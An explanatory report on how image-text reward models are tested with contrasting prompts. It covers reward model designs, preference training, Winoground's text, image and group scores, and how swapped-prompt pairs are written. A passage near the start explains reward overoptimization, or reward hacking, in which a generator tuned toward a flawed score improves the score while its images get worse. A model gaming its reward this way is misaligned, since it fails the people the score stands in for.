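# Testing image-text reward models with contrasting prompts

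## Image-text reward models and compositional meaning

An image-text reward model takes an image and a text prompt and returns a single score, which should be higher when the image answers the prompt better. Builders of text-to-image systems use these models in place of human judges, who are slow and expensive. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the scoring into two parts: whether the image shows what the prompt describes and whether people would find it attractive.

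An image-text reward model gives an image x and a prompt c a score r(x, c). For a picture of a black mug full of red liquid, the prompt "a black mug with red liquid" should score higher than "a red mug with black liquid". Checking this takes one image and two prompts, and no human ratings. Understanding the check requires some knowledge of how people use these scores and where the scores come from.

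### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A generator makes n images for the same prompt, each from different random noise, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the image with the highest score r(x, c). The generator doesn't change, so the method works even on a commercial system that provides only its output. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues) ranked three to nine images per prompt from DALL-E 3 and SD-XL. Selecting images with a good scoring method raised average human ratings of how well the image matched the prompt by 0.2 to 0.3 on a five-point scale. Larger n is common in research. For example, *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows images picked from 64. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier stage that selects, from four generators, the one with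 the highest average score for the prompt, and only that generator makes further batches.

Every picture delivered this way costs n pictures generated. The alternative is to change the generator's weights so that its first attempt already scores well. In the reinforcement-learning version, training looks for the generator p_new that maximises

average of r(x, c) − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_ref).

The average is over prompts and the images that p_new generates for them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new generator's distribution of images has moved from that of the original, p_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. When β is zero, the generator is trained only to maximize the score.

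One widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each image's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then makes the above-average images more likely. Xu and colleagues instead passed gradients directly back through their reward model into the generator, which they could do because the reward model is a neural network. They did this at one of the later steps, chosen at random, of the generator's 40 denoising steps, because before about step 30 the scores did not reliably separate good images from bad. They also kept some of the generator's original training loss to keep it stable.

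All of these methods favour images that the score overrates as well as images that are good. Suppose r(x, c) is the human judgement plus some error. The top-scoring image out of four is probably decent, but the top-scoring image out of four thousand is much more likely to rank first because of an unusually large error in its favour. Reward overoptimization means optimizing a generator so far towards a flawed score that its images get worse by human judgement while the score keeps rising. "Reward hacking" is a near-synonym, and both are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The KL penalty limits how far the generator moves from its starting point, but it does not make the score more accurate.

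GRPO can also amplify noise in the reward scores. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that traced much reward hacking to "illusory advantages" from unreliable scores, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. Three images that score 0.701, 0.700 and 0.699 get the same standardised values as three that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so a difference that is pure noise affects training as strongly as a real one.

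### Four ways to produce a score

Reward models differ mainly in the point at which the prompt and the image first meet inside the computation.

The oldest design processes the image and the text separately and compares them only at the end. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with their texts. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other does the same for a text. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, training takes a batch of N matching pairs and computes all N × N similarities between images and texts. It then adjusts the networks to raise the similarities of matching pairs and lower the rest. The vectors have length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which can serve as the reward r(x, c). *CLIPScore* (2021) found that this cosine agreed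 with human judgements of image captions better than earlier metrics did, without needing a human-written caption for comparison. Image-generation researchers then used the same score to judge the image instead of the caption.

PickScore, from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, and HPSv2, from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, keep this design and train CLIP further on human choices between images. With E for the two encoders and T for a learned scaling constant, the score is

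r(x, c) = T · E_text(c) · E_image(x).

The text encoder encodes each prompt without access to the image, so the difference in score between two prompts on one image is T · E_image(x) · (E_text(c₁) − E_text(c₂)). If the encoder gives the two mug prompts nearly the same vector, their scores will be close for any image, however clear.

ImageReward combines the image and text earlier. Xu and colleagues took features from BLIP, another image-text model, and combined them by cross-attention, which lets the processing of one input draw on particular parts of the other. A small fully connected network then reduces the result to a single number.

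HPSv3 starts from a vision-language model (VLM), in practice a large language model that also takes images. The image and text pass through the same network, and a small regression head on top produces the score. The head outputs a mean and a spread, so each score is a bell curve and training can allow for doubtful human labels. Ma and colleagues identify the VLM as Qwen2-VL-7B, but Su and colleagues say it is the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This discrepancy matters for any comparison of HPSv3 with its base model.

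The remaining design does without a head and puts a question to the VLM. For VQAScore, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, insert the prompt into a template, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its answer:

r(x, c) = P("Yes" | x, question about c).

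"Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation" computes its VQAScore with off-the-shelf models and with a new model, CLIP-FlanT5. In many VLMs, the image comes before the question, so the question cannot affect how the network encodes the image. In CLIP-FlanT5, the question can affect how the image is encoded, and the image can affect how the question is encoded.

UnifiedReward (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025, *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*) instead has the VLM write its verdict, either as a rating of one image or as a sentence stating which of two images is better. A written rating is easy to read but coarse. On a whole-number scale from one to five, an image will often get the same rating for two slightly different prompts, whereas two probabilities are hardly ever equal. Lin and colleagues likewise hold that measuring how well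 an image matches a text requires a model that exposes the probabilities of its answers, not just the answers.

| Model | Starting point | How the score comes out | Human judgements behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues | CLIP-H | scaled dot product of two vectors | about 584,000 choices |
| HPSv2, Wu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-H/14 | scaled dot product of two vectors | about 645,000 choices |
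| ImageReward, Xu and colleagues | BLIP | cross-attention, then a scoring head | about 137,000 comparisons |
| HPSv3, Ma and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | VLM, then a regression head | 1.17 million comparisons |
| VQAScore, Lin and colleagues | CLIP-FlanT5 or another VLM | probability of "Yes" | none |
| UnifiedReward, Wang and colleagues | a pre-trained VLM | written rating or ranking | about 236,000 samples, including video and question answering |

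Researchers still use the reward models of 2023. Su and colleagues list CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 as widely used, and add VQAScore and UnifiedReward as more recent alternatives. *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) fits and tests its rewards on the choices of 631 users in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. But researchers' choices of baselines and data are weak evidence of which reward models companies use for commercial image generators, and those may well be private.

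### Learning from preferences

Human preference data nearly always comes as shared-prompt pairs: one prompt, two images, and a record of which image somebody preferred. To turn such records into a score, most builders use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Call the preferred image x_w and the other x_l. Then

P(x_w preferred) = sigmoid(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

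Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P over all pairs. Kirstain et al. and Wu et al. write the objective as a softmax over the two scores, which is the same formula when there are only two images. When annotators rank a longer list, every pair in it is used for training, so the four to nine images per prompt in ImageReward's data yield up to 36 comparisons.

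The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt, so adding five points to every image's score for one prompt but not another leaves the loss unchanged. Preference training therefore does not directly constrain how one image's scores for two different prompts compare, which is the comparison the mug example relies on.

A second problem is that annotators weigh several criteria, but the dataset records only which image they preferred. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to consider both how well the image matches the text and how good it looks, and they acknowledge that the two can conflict. Ma and colleagues asked annotators to choose based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence.

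Suppose the prompt is "a black mug with red liquid". The first image is sharp, well lit and correct, while the second is blurred and shows a red mug with black liquid. Nearly everyone picks the first. A model that has learned which colour belongs to the mug predicts that choice, but so does a model that has learned to score sharp pictures higher, so both get the same loss. Their predictions would differ only on pairs where the less attractive image is the correct one, and in those the annotator may well have chosen the more attractive image anyway. Su and colleagues call this reliance on image quality an aesthetic shortcut.

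How well looks alone predict human preferences seems to depend on the image collection. Wu and colleagues tested an aesthetics predictor, which rates images without using the prompt, on the human choices they had collected. It agreed with those choices 76.8% of the time, compared with 65.1% for plain CLIP, which does use the prompt, and 78.1% agreement between annotators. On Pick-a-Pic, however, Kirstain and colleagues found that the same sort of predictor did no better than random guessing. This is probably because the first test mixes real photographs with images from nine generators of very uneven quality, while the Pick-a-Pic images come from a few related models. Even so, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often picked prettier images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of the prompt.

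### Compositional meaning and minimal pairs

The part of the prompt most at risk from this is its compositional meaning, the part that depends on how the words combine. Four kinds matter here, each with an example and a rearrangement:

- Attribute binding, or which property belongs to which object: "a black mug with red liquid", "a red mug with black liquid".
- Relation, or where things stand to one another: "the moon is over the cow", "the cow is over the moon".
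- Role, or who does what to whom: "the horse is eating the grass", "the grass is eating the horse".
- Number, or how many of each: "three white and two brown eggs", "two white and three brown eggs".

In each case the two prompts contain exactly the same words. A model that scores a prompt only by which words it contains, ignoring their order, must give both the same score. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour. A simpler test of number is also possible, in which one word changes, as in "four stop signs" and "five stop signs".

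Li and colleagues add comparison, negation and universal statements ("all", "every") to the list, and class these, along with number, as advanced skills. In their study, people rated how well images matched their prompts. DALL-E 3, the best generator they tested, averaged 4.3 out of 5 on prompts without the advanced skills and 3.4 on prompts with them. Generators do make these mistakes, and a reward model that doesn't detect them won't penalize them.

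Linguists have long used minimal pairs to isolate a single distinction. A minimal pair is two expressions that differ in one element and, as a result, in meaning or acceptability. "Pat" and "bat" show that English speakers treat p and b as different sounds. "The cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps" show that a verb has to agree with its subject. Everything else in the pair is constant, so any difference in a speaker's response must come from the element that differs.

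A contrasting prompt applies the linguistic idea of a minimal pair to reward models. Its wording is close to that of the original prompt, but it describes a different scene. The two prompts often differ more than a linguist would allow in a minimal pair, since swapping "black" and "red" changes two words and the colours of two things. The image is the same for both prompts.

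## Why changing only the prompt isolates meaning, and how the answers are scored

The score for a picture of a mug can be high because the prompt describes the mug correctly, because the picture is well lit, or because the prompt is an ordinary sort of sentence. It helps to write these as separate parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + b(c) + m(x, c).

The image part, a(x), is the part of the score that depends only on the picture. In a reward model trained on human preferences, it probably reflects mostly how good the picture looks. The prompt part, b(c), depends only on the prompt's wording. The matching part, m(x, c), is the rest of the score, and only this part depends on how the image and the prompt fit together.

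Any table of scores for a large collection of images and a large collection of prompts can be split into three terms that add up to each score. Let a(x) be the average score of image x over all the prompts, let b(c) be the average score of prompt c over all the images minus the overall average, and let m(x, c) be the remainder. This split describes the scores and doesn't imply that the network computes three separate terms.

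### What cancels and what stays

In a shared-prompt pair, the prompt part cancels and the image part stays:

r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) = [a(x_w) − a(x_l)] + [m(x_w, c) − m(x_l, c)].

A model can therefore fit preference data by learning a(x) well and m(x, c) badly, which is the aesthetic shortcut. With one image and two prompts, the opposite happens:

r(x, c₀) − r(x, c₁) = [b(c₀) − b(c₁)] + [m(x, c₀) − m(x, c₁)].

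Now a(x) cancels, however large it is. Su and colleagues give this argument for testing reward models with a fixed image, and they use the same cancellation to train one. They split the score into only two parts, an average over prompts and a residual, which they treat as the match between image and text. But the residual still contains b(c). A model that scores "a black mug with red liquid" above "a red mug with black liquid" on every picture will be right whenever the first prompt is true. Su and colleagues rely on both prompts being naturally worded, which should keep the difference in b(c) small but doesn't make it zero. If the false prompts sound odd, a model can pass by choosing the prompt that reads better, without using the image.

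A second image removes b(c) too. Let x₀ show a black mug with red liquid and x₁ a red mug with black liquid, and let c₀ and c₁ be the prompts that describe them. Add the scores of the two true pairings and subtract the scores of the two false ones:

D = r(x₀, c₀) + r(x₁, c₁) − r(x₀, c₁) − r(x₁, c₀).

Each image appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does each prompt. All the a and b terms cancel, leaving

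D = m(x₀, c₀) + m(x₁, c₁) − m(x₀, c₁) − m(x₁, c₀).

If D is positive, the model scores the true pairing of images and prompts above the swapped one. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction and use it to check whether the effect of one factor depends on another.

The cancellation only works for effects that add, and whether they add depends on the scale of the score. VQAScore, for example, is a probability, so it can't go above 1. If the first image scores 0.99 with the true prompt and 0.95 with the false one, and the second scores 0.50 and 0.55, then D is −0.01 and the swapped pairing scores higher. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), D is about +1.45 for the same probabilities. The choice between these scales doesn't affect which of two prompts scores higher on a single image, because the larger probability also has the larger log-odds.

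### Why a bag-of-words scorer ties

The two mug prompts contain the same words, so a pure bag-of-words scorer gives them equal scores on every image, and D = 0. Recognising mugs and colours doesn't help, since they appear in both pictures. When one word changes instead, say from "four" to "five", a bag-of-words scorer can get the answer right by associating the word "four" with pictures of four things. Prompts that only rearrange words therefore give stronger evidence about compositional meaning.

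The effect of the tie depends on the scoring rule. A perfect bag-of-words scorer gets 0% if the true prompt must score strictly higher, and 50% if ties earn half a point. Neural text encoders process words in order and almost never produce exact ties. A model that is nearly a bag-of-words scorer gives the two prompts slightly different scores, but the difference has little to do with the picture, so its pairwise accuracy is around 50%.

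### How Winoground works

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the two-image, two-prompt design and the usual ways of scoring it. It adapts the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense in language models with pairs of nearly identical sentences. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Winoground adds a picture for each sentence, and the two sentences in a pair use the same words in a different order, as in "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree".

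Four people with long experience in vision-and-language research and computational linguistics wrote the captions and looked for matching photographs in the Getty Images library. A set qualified if the annotator preferred the two true pairings to the two false ones, and if both captions contained the same words, or at least the same word parts, in a different order. The 400 resulting sets contain 800 images, 800 captions and 1,600 possible pairings within the sets, half of them true. This is small for a machine-learning dataset, because Thrush and colleagues meant it for testing, not training, and chose clean expert labels over size.

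The annotators also tagged each set by what the captions swap. The swap involves objects, usually noun phrases, in 141 sets, relations (verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs) in 233, and both in 26. The last group includes pairs such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", which share word parts but not whole words, so a bag-of-words scorer doesn't have to give both captions the same score.

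Each set yields four scores, and Thrush and colleagues define three ways to pass:

- The text score counts a set if the model picks the right caption for both images: r(x₀, c₀) > r(x₀, c₁) and r(x₁, c₁) > r(x₁, c₀).
- The image score counts it if the model picks the right image for both captions: r(x₀, c₀) > r(x₁, c₀) and r(x₁, c₁) > r(x₀, c₁).
- The group score counts it if the set passes both.

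Pairwise accuracy uses the same comparisons as the text score but counts each image separately, so a set with one right answer out of two earns half credit instead of none. If pairwise accuracy is A, the text score can be anywhere from 2A − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to A.

### Three score tables for the two mugs

The numbers below are invented. Each row gives the scores of one imaginary reward model on the four pairings of mug pictures and prompts.

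| Model | r(x₀, c₀) | r(x₀, c₁) | r(x₁, c₀) | r(x₁, c₁) | Right prompts | Text | Image | Group | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1 of 2 | fail | fail | fail | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 2 of 2 | pass | pass | pass | 0.05 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 2 of 2 | pass | fail | fail | 0.06 |

Model A scores c₀ 0.01 higher than c₁ on both images, and x₁ 0.02 higher than x₀ for both prompts. Each of the four scores is therefore the sum of an image part and a prompt part, and neither part depends on whether the prompt matches the image. The model still has a pairwise accuracy of 50%, because the prompt it scores higher is true of one of the two images. Someone who saw only the 50% might think the model understands half of the cases.

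Model B gives 0.33 and 0.34 to the true pairings and 0.30 and 0.32 to the false ones. Both true pairings score above both false ones, so the model passes every test.

Model C chooses the right prompt for both images, by 0.03 each time. But for "a black mug with red liquid" it gives 0.38 to the picture of the red mug and only 0.33 to the correct picture. The red mug picture is prettier, and its scores average 0.395, against 0.315 for the other. Measured by D, model C matches prompts to images slightly better than model B, but it fails the image score and therefore the group score.

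A set passes the image score only if half of D is larger than the gap between the two images' average scores. This rule, written here in this report's notation, follows from the algebra in *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026). Model B meets this condition, since half of D is 0.025 and the gap is 0.015. Model C fails because its gap of 0.08 is larger than half of D, which is 0.03.

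That gap can come from content the two prompts share rather than from beauty. An image with a larger, clearer mug will score higher for both prompts because both mention a mug. This is a kind of matching, but it doesn't help tell the prompts apart, and with only two prompts, a two-by-two table can't distinguish it from the effect of a better-looking picture. Anudeep and Poddar's main examples are CLIP models, which weren't trained on which pictures people like, and their gap depends on how close each image is to the content the two captions share.

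Because of model C's mistake, a user who asked for a black mug with red liquid would get the red mug in best-of-n selection. The probe with a fixed image would still give model C full marks, and rightly, since it measures whether the score reflects the difference in meaning, not whether that difference changes the score enough to outweigh a prettier picture.

In the reverse case, scores of 0.36, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.32, in the same order, pass the image score but fail the text score because the model favours the wording of c₀. Best-of-n selection would work properly here, since b(c) is the same for every image made from one prompt. Anudeep and Poddar found that a standard CLIP model passed only the text score on 88 of the 400 Winoground sets and only the image score on 9.

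### Chance levels

A model that assigned its four scores at random would pick the right caption for a given image half the time, and for both images a quarter of the time. The image score also has a chance level of one in four.

The chance rate for the group score is one in six, or 16.67%. To pass, both true pairings must score above both false ones. With random scores, any two of the four pairings are equally likely to rank in the top two, which gives six possibilities, and only one of them has both true pairings on top. Multiplying the one-quarter chance rates of the text and image conditions would give the wrong answer because both conditions use the same four scores.

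This assumes that the scores are independent random numbers, but a model that fails to understand a caption may not produce scores like that. If one image is much prettier, the model will choose it for both captions and fail the image score. If one caption has a much higher b(c), the model will choose it for both images and fail the text score. A model with no matching at all can therefore score anywhere from zero to the chance level, depending on how large its image and prompt parts are.

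### The first results

Thrush and colleagues tested 19 versions of the image-text models of the time. The table lists a selection of them, ordered by text score, with scores given as percentages of the 400 sets.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA (matching head) | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
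| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

Nine of the 19 models beat chance on the text score, but none did on the image score or the group score. It made no clear difference whether a model encoded the image and caption separately, as CLIP does, or processed them together, as VinVL, UNITER and VisualBERT do. All of them scored far below the human annotators. These results are from 2022, and later models do much better. GPT-4.1 reached a group score of 69.75% in a 2025 test.

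The sets in which both photographs come from the same series illustrate the prompt part of the test. The people, background and lighting hardly change between the two photographs. CLIP's text score on these sets was 8.7%, far below the 25% that random scores would give. CLIP mostly chose the same caption for both pictures. Humans scored 95.65% on the same sets.

For the human figures, at least ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each of the 1,600 pairings. Each worker saw one image with one caption and answered whether they matched. The share of "yes" answers served as the human r(x, c). This format works badly for some sets. In one set, the first picture shows a child looking at people through a magnifying glass, and the second shows a child holding the glass while looking at them. All ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures, and the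 resulting tie counted as a failure. Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would do considerably better if they saw both images and both captions at once. The annotators who built the sets would by definition score 100%, so 85.5% is a cautious estimate of human ability.

### Sampling error and "near chance"

The standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of independent comparisons. Winoground has 800 images, each with two candidate captions. At p = 0.5 and n = 800, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a model that guesses will score between 46.5% and 53.5% about 95% of the time.

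Su and colleagues describe several reward models as near chance on Winoground, with pairwise accuracies of 54.2% for HPSv2, 54.6% for PickScore, 55.4% for CLIP and 56.8% for ImageReward. If each figure comes from all 800 comparisons, all four are more than two standard errors above 50%, so their scores very probably reflect some of the difference in meaning. But each model still gives the wrong caption the higher score in more than 40% of comparisons. The order of the four is much less certain, because the whole range from HPSv2 to ImageReward is 2.6 points and the standard error of a difference between two separately measured accuracies is about 2.5. Comparing those two models set by set could be more precise, since both would be tested on the same items.

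Calculating the 1.8 points also requires assuming that the two answers within a set are unrelated. That is false for a model like A, which gets exactly one right in every set, so its accuracy would be 50% with no sampling error. The assumption seems reasonable for CLIP. If its answers on the two images were unrelated, a pairwise accuracy of 55.4% would imply a text score of 0.554 × 0.554, or 30.7%, and Thrush and colleagues measured 30.75%. The match could be partly luck, especially if the two teams used different versions of CLIP.

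Scores on small subsets need more careful interpretation. On the 26 sets that exchange both objects and relations, CLIP had a higher text score than the human annotators, 80.77% against 76.92%, but this is a difference of only one set, 21 against 20.

The standard error of the group score at chance level is about 1.9 points. VinVL's 14.5% is within the range of random scores, but CLIP's 8% is more than four standard errors below chance, which is too far to be random variation. CLIP probably scores this low because one image in a set often scores higher for both captions, as with model C.

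### The dispute over the group score

A metric on which working models do significantly worse than random numbers invites suspicion. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score systematically underestimates what models can do. It imposes four separate conditions on a two-by-two set, and they propose a single one:

r(x₀, c₀) + r(x₁, c₁) > r(x₀, c₁) + r(x₁, c₀).

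This is the condition D > 0. It is easier to meet than the text score or the image score, because adding the two inequalities of either score gives D > 0. Model C passes, and so does the mirror case. Random scores pass half the time, because two images and two captions can be paired in only two ways. The difference between the metrics grows for larger sets. With three images and three captions, random scores pass the group score with probability 1/60 and the matching condition with probability 1/6.

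Zhu and colleagues add that training can turn a model's pass on matching into a pass on the group score without using the correct answers. For each set, the training uses the pairing with the higher total and continues until the model fits it. If that pairing was right, the retrained model passes the group score.

A procedure called Test-Time Matching extends this. The model first pairs the images with the captions in every set, and the procedure keeps only the sets with the widest margin between the two possible pairings, usually 15% to 30% of them. It trains the model on those pairings as if they were correct, has the retrained model pair every set again, and lowers the required margin. After about ten rounds for CLIP-type models, the training covers nearly all the sets. The results on Winoground, in percent, were as follows.

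| Model | Group score | Matching | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | 65.44 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 | 72.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | not applied |

SigLIP is a pair of encoders similar to CLIP. Much of the jump from the second column to the third comes from the third being an easier condition. CLIP rises from 7% to 60%, but random scores would also rise, from 17% to 50%. Still, 60% on 400 sets is about four standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so the criticism is right on its main point, that a group score below one in six does not mean a model is worse than guessing at what the captions mean.

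Anudeep and Poddar reach a similar result by sorting the failures. A standard CLIP model failed the image score on 355 of the 400 sets. In 213 of those failures (60%), D was positive and the gap between the images was at least half of D. Across five CLIP and SigLIP models, the share was 60% to 64%. Some of these cases must be luck, because a model with no ability to match images to text and large gaps between images would have a positive D in about half of its failures. The excess over one half is therefore a better sign of real matching than the full share.

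Zhu and colleagues also say that GPT-4.1's 91.38% is the first result above estimated human performance on Winoground, but they compare the model's matching score with the human group score of 85.5%. The group score counts the sets that passed both the text and image tests, so adding the human text and image scores and subtracting the group score gives the share that passed at least one, which is 92.5%. Every set that passes at least one test also passes matching. The human matching score is therefore at least 92.5%, slightly above GPT-4.1's.

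The more basic reply is that matching assumes someone has already sorted the images and captions into sets with exactly one caption per image, which helps the model a lot. In the mirror case, the model scores c₀ and c₁ at 0.36 and 0.30 on the first image and at 0.33 and 0.32 on the second, so it picks the wrong prompt for the second image. Matching corrects this because the model favours c₀ more strongly on the first image, which leaves c₁ for the second. A model that sees one image with two prompts can't use elimination. With one image there is only one comparison, so matching and pairwise accuracy are the same.

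Zhu and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the sets. They pooled all the images and captions and found the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. On Winoground, SigLIP-B16 matched 44.38% of the images to the right caption, and 46.78% after the iterative training. Choosing from hundreds of captions is harder than choosing from two, so the drop from 67% doesn't measure the value of the sets exactly. On ColorSwap, whose prompts exchange colours as the mug prompts do, the model scored 88% with or without the sets. Even the pooled version relies on each caption belonging to only one image.

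Anudeep and Poddar's experiments make the dependence clearer. They average the vectors of the two captions in a set and remove the component of each image's vector that points in the direction of that average. This removes what the captions share and leaves their difference. They prove that this step never changes which caption scores higher on an image, and that it makes the group score equal to the original text score. For the standard CLIP model, the group score rose from 9% to 31%. When they used the average of an unrelated pair of captions instead, it fell to 7%. A prompt listing the nouns in the caption gave 7.25%, and the best of several corrections that treat every set alike gave 9.75%. Averaging the two captions that scored highest for each image in a collection gave 14.5%, but the gain disappeared with sixteen captions.

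A reward model that passes the matching test may still choose the wrong image in best-of-n selection, where there is only one prompt, so the difference in a(x) doesn't cancel and the prettier image keeps its advantage. The image score is the Winoground measure closest to this situation, but it can't distinguish a model that misses the meaning from one that detects it but gives more weight to looks. Comparing two prompts on the same image can distinguish them, provided that neither prompt has an advantage in its wording.

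## How contrasting prompts are written and checked

Most writers of contrasting prompts start with a prompt that is true of the image and edit it to get a false one. The edit determines which ability the pair tests.

### Seven edits

Swapping attributes exchanges the properties of two things. "A man in a purple shirt is carrying a brown suitcase" becomes "A man in a brown shirt is carrying a purple suitcase", and only a model that links each colour to its object can identify which sentence matches an image. The example comes from Winoground-T2I, a large collection of sentence pairs that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis*. Any visible property can be swapped. Another pair turns a satin teddy bear with a furry bow into a furry bear with a satin bow.

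Swapping roles tests whether a model can tell who does what to whom, as in "An old person kisses a young person" and "A young person kisses an old person". The picture has to show who is acting, so a kiss on the cheek works, but a kiss on the lips doesn't because it makes both sentences true.

A writer can replace a relation with its opposite, so that an umbrella on top of a spoon becomes an umbrella underneath a spoon. This works for "left" and "above" but not for "next to", which has no opposite. Swapping the two nouns has the same effect and keeps all the words, so it is the stricter test. Doing both restores the original meaning, because a knife on a cutting board is the same scene as a cutting board under a knife.

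Changing a count by one tests counting more strictly than a large change, because a model can tell four cars from twelve by how crowded the street looks. Raising the number is safer for any single pair than lowering it, because if there are four cars on the street, "five cars" is false but "three cars" is true in the loose sense of "at least three". But if every pair raises the number, a model can pass by always scoring the smaller number higher, so a probe needs edits in both directions.

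Replacing a word, such as "cat" with "dog" in "a man tripping over a cat", mainly tests recognition, and a bag-of-words scorer can pass. These pairs are still worth including because if a model can't tell a cat from a dog, its mistakes on swapped sentences about cats and dogs reveal little about composition.

A prompt can be made false by adding a detail that the picture lacks, such as a dog beside the red car and the white sheep. A good model should give the picture a lower score for this prompt because part of the request is missing. The false prompt is always longer with this kind of change, so a model that favours short prompts also passes. SugarCrepe, a benchmark that Su and colleagues converted into shared-image pairs, keeps added, replaced and swapped words in separate parts, so users can tell the weaknesses of each kind of change apart.

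Prompts with negation test whether a model accounts for a small word that reverses the meaning. "No dog on the sofa" contains "dog" and "sofa", so a bag-of-words scorer may rate it highly for a picture of a dog on a sofa. But a model could pass just by giving negative sentences lower scores in general. One Winoground-T2I pair avoids this by keeping the negation in both sentences. In one, the fish in the tank has stripes and the fish in the bowl doesn't. The other sentence swaps the tank and the bowl.

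### From hand-written pairs to templates

Four experts wrote Winoground's 400 sets by hand. Zhu, Sun and colleagues report that Diwan and colleagues (2022) identified only half of these sets as truly about composition, and that some captions are too vague to give to an image generator. Winoground-T2I starts from the 200 compositional sets and uses templates to make more. It contains sentences but no images because it is meant to test generators.

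Each pair has to meet five requirements:

- Literal similarity: the two sentences have the same elements and differ in word order or negation.
- Frequency difference: the second sentence is no more common in ordinary language than the first.
- Reasonability: both make sense, if only in a cartoon or a children's book.
- Visualizability: both bring a clear picture to mind.
- Discrimination: the two pictures look different.

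In the first sentence of one seed pair, a dog uses a wheelchair next to a person, and in the second, the dog and the person swap places. From this pair the researchers extracted the template "[Object1] [Action] [Object2] next to [Object3]" and a rule to swap Object1 and Object3. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote new first sentences with a similar pattern, such as "A kid is flying a giant butterfly kite behind a cat". Applying the rule produces the second sentence, in which a cat flies the kite behind a kid.

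At first GPT-3.5 wrote both sentences at once, but the second often broke the rule. It was sometimes jumbled and sometimes a passive version of the first with the same meaning. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 invent only the first sentence. According to the instructions in their supplement, they asked for the swap in a separate request, in which they named the phrases to exchange and told GPT-3.5 to leave the other words alone.

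The frequency requirement suits a test of generators, which do worse on unusual scenes, but it can make a probe for reward models misleading. For example, a child flying a kite is a more ordinary scene than a cat flying one. If all the pictures showed the ordinary scene, a model could get full marks by always preferring the more ordinary sentence.

Most of the drafts were unusable. The researchers set out 14 criteria for a valid pair, and their examples of rejected pairs show how many ways there are to fail:

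- "A bridge builds an engineer" makes no sense.
- A boat on the dock and a fisherman on the pier can trade places without any change in meaning, since the two words name much the same thing.
- No picture can show whether the cake or its frosting is the bitter part.
- A library with more shelves than books may no longer look like a library.

GPT-3.5 applied the criteria first and cut 48,344 pairs to 27,626. Fifteen annotators and two checkers then reviewed the remaining pairs and removed more than half, partly because of duplicates, leaving 11,479. Two other evaluators looked at a sample of 100 and accepted all but one, which depended on the difference between fuchsia and purple.

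The pairs fall into 20 categories, which cover relations (such as action and direction), comparisons (such as height and weight) and single attributes (such as colour, number and texture). Only 16% of the pairs belong to a single category. This overlap makes the pairs more like real prompts, but it also makes errors harder to diagnose. In 44% of the pairs, the two sentences differ in two or more categories, so a wrong answer isn't enough to tell which one the model got wrong.

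Mechanical swapping also introduces grammatical errors. In the published examples, "Four dogs in a doghouse and one dog barking outside" becomes "One dogs in a doghouse and four dog barking outside", and another swap produces "an circular lock". A reward model could reject those sentences for their grammar without using the picture.

### What Winoground-T2I found about metrics in 2023

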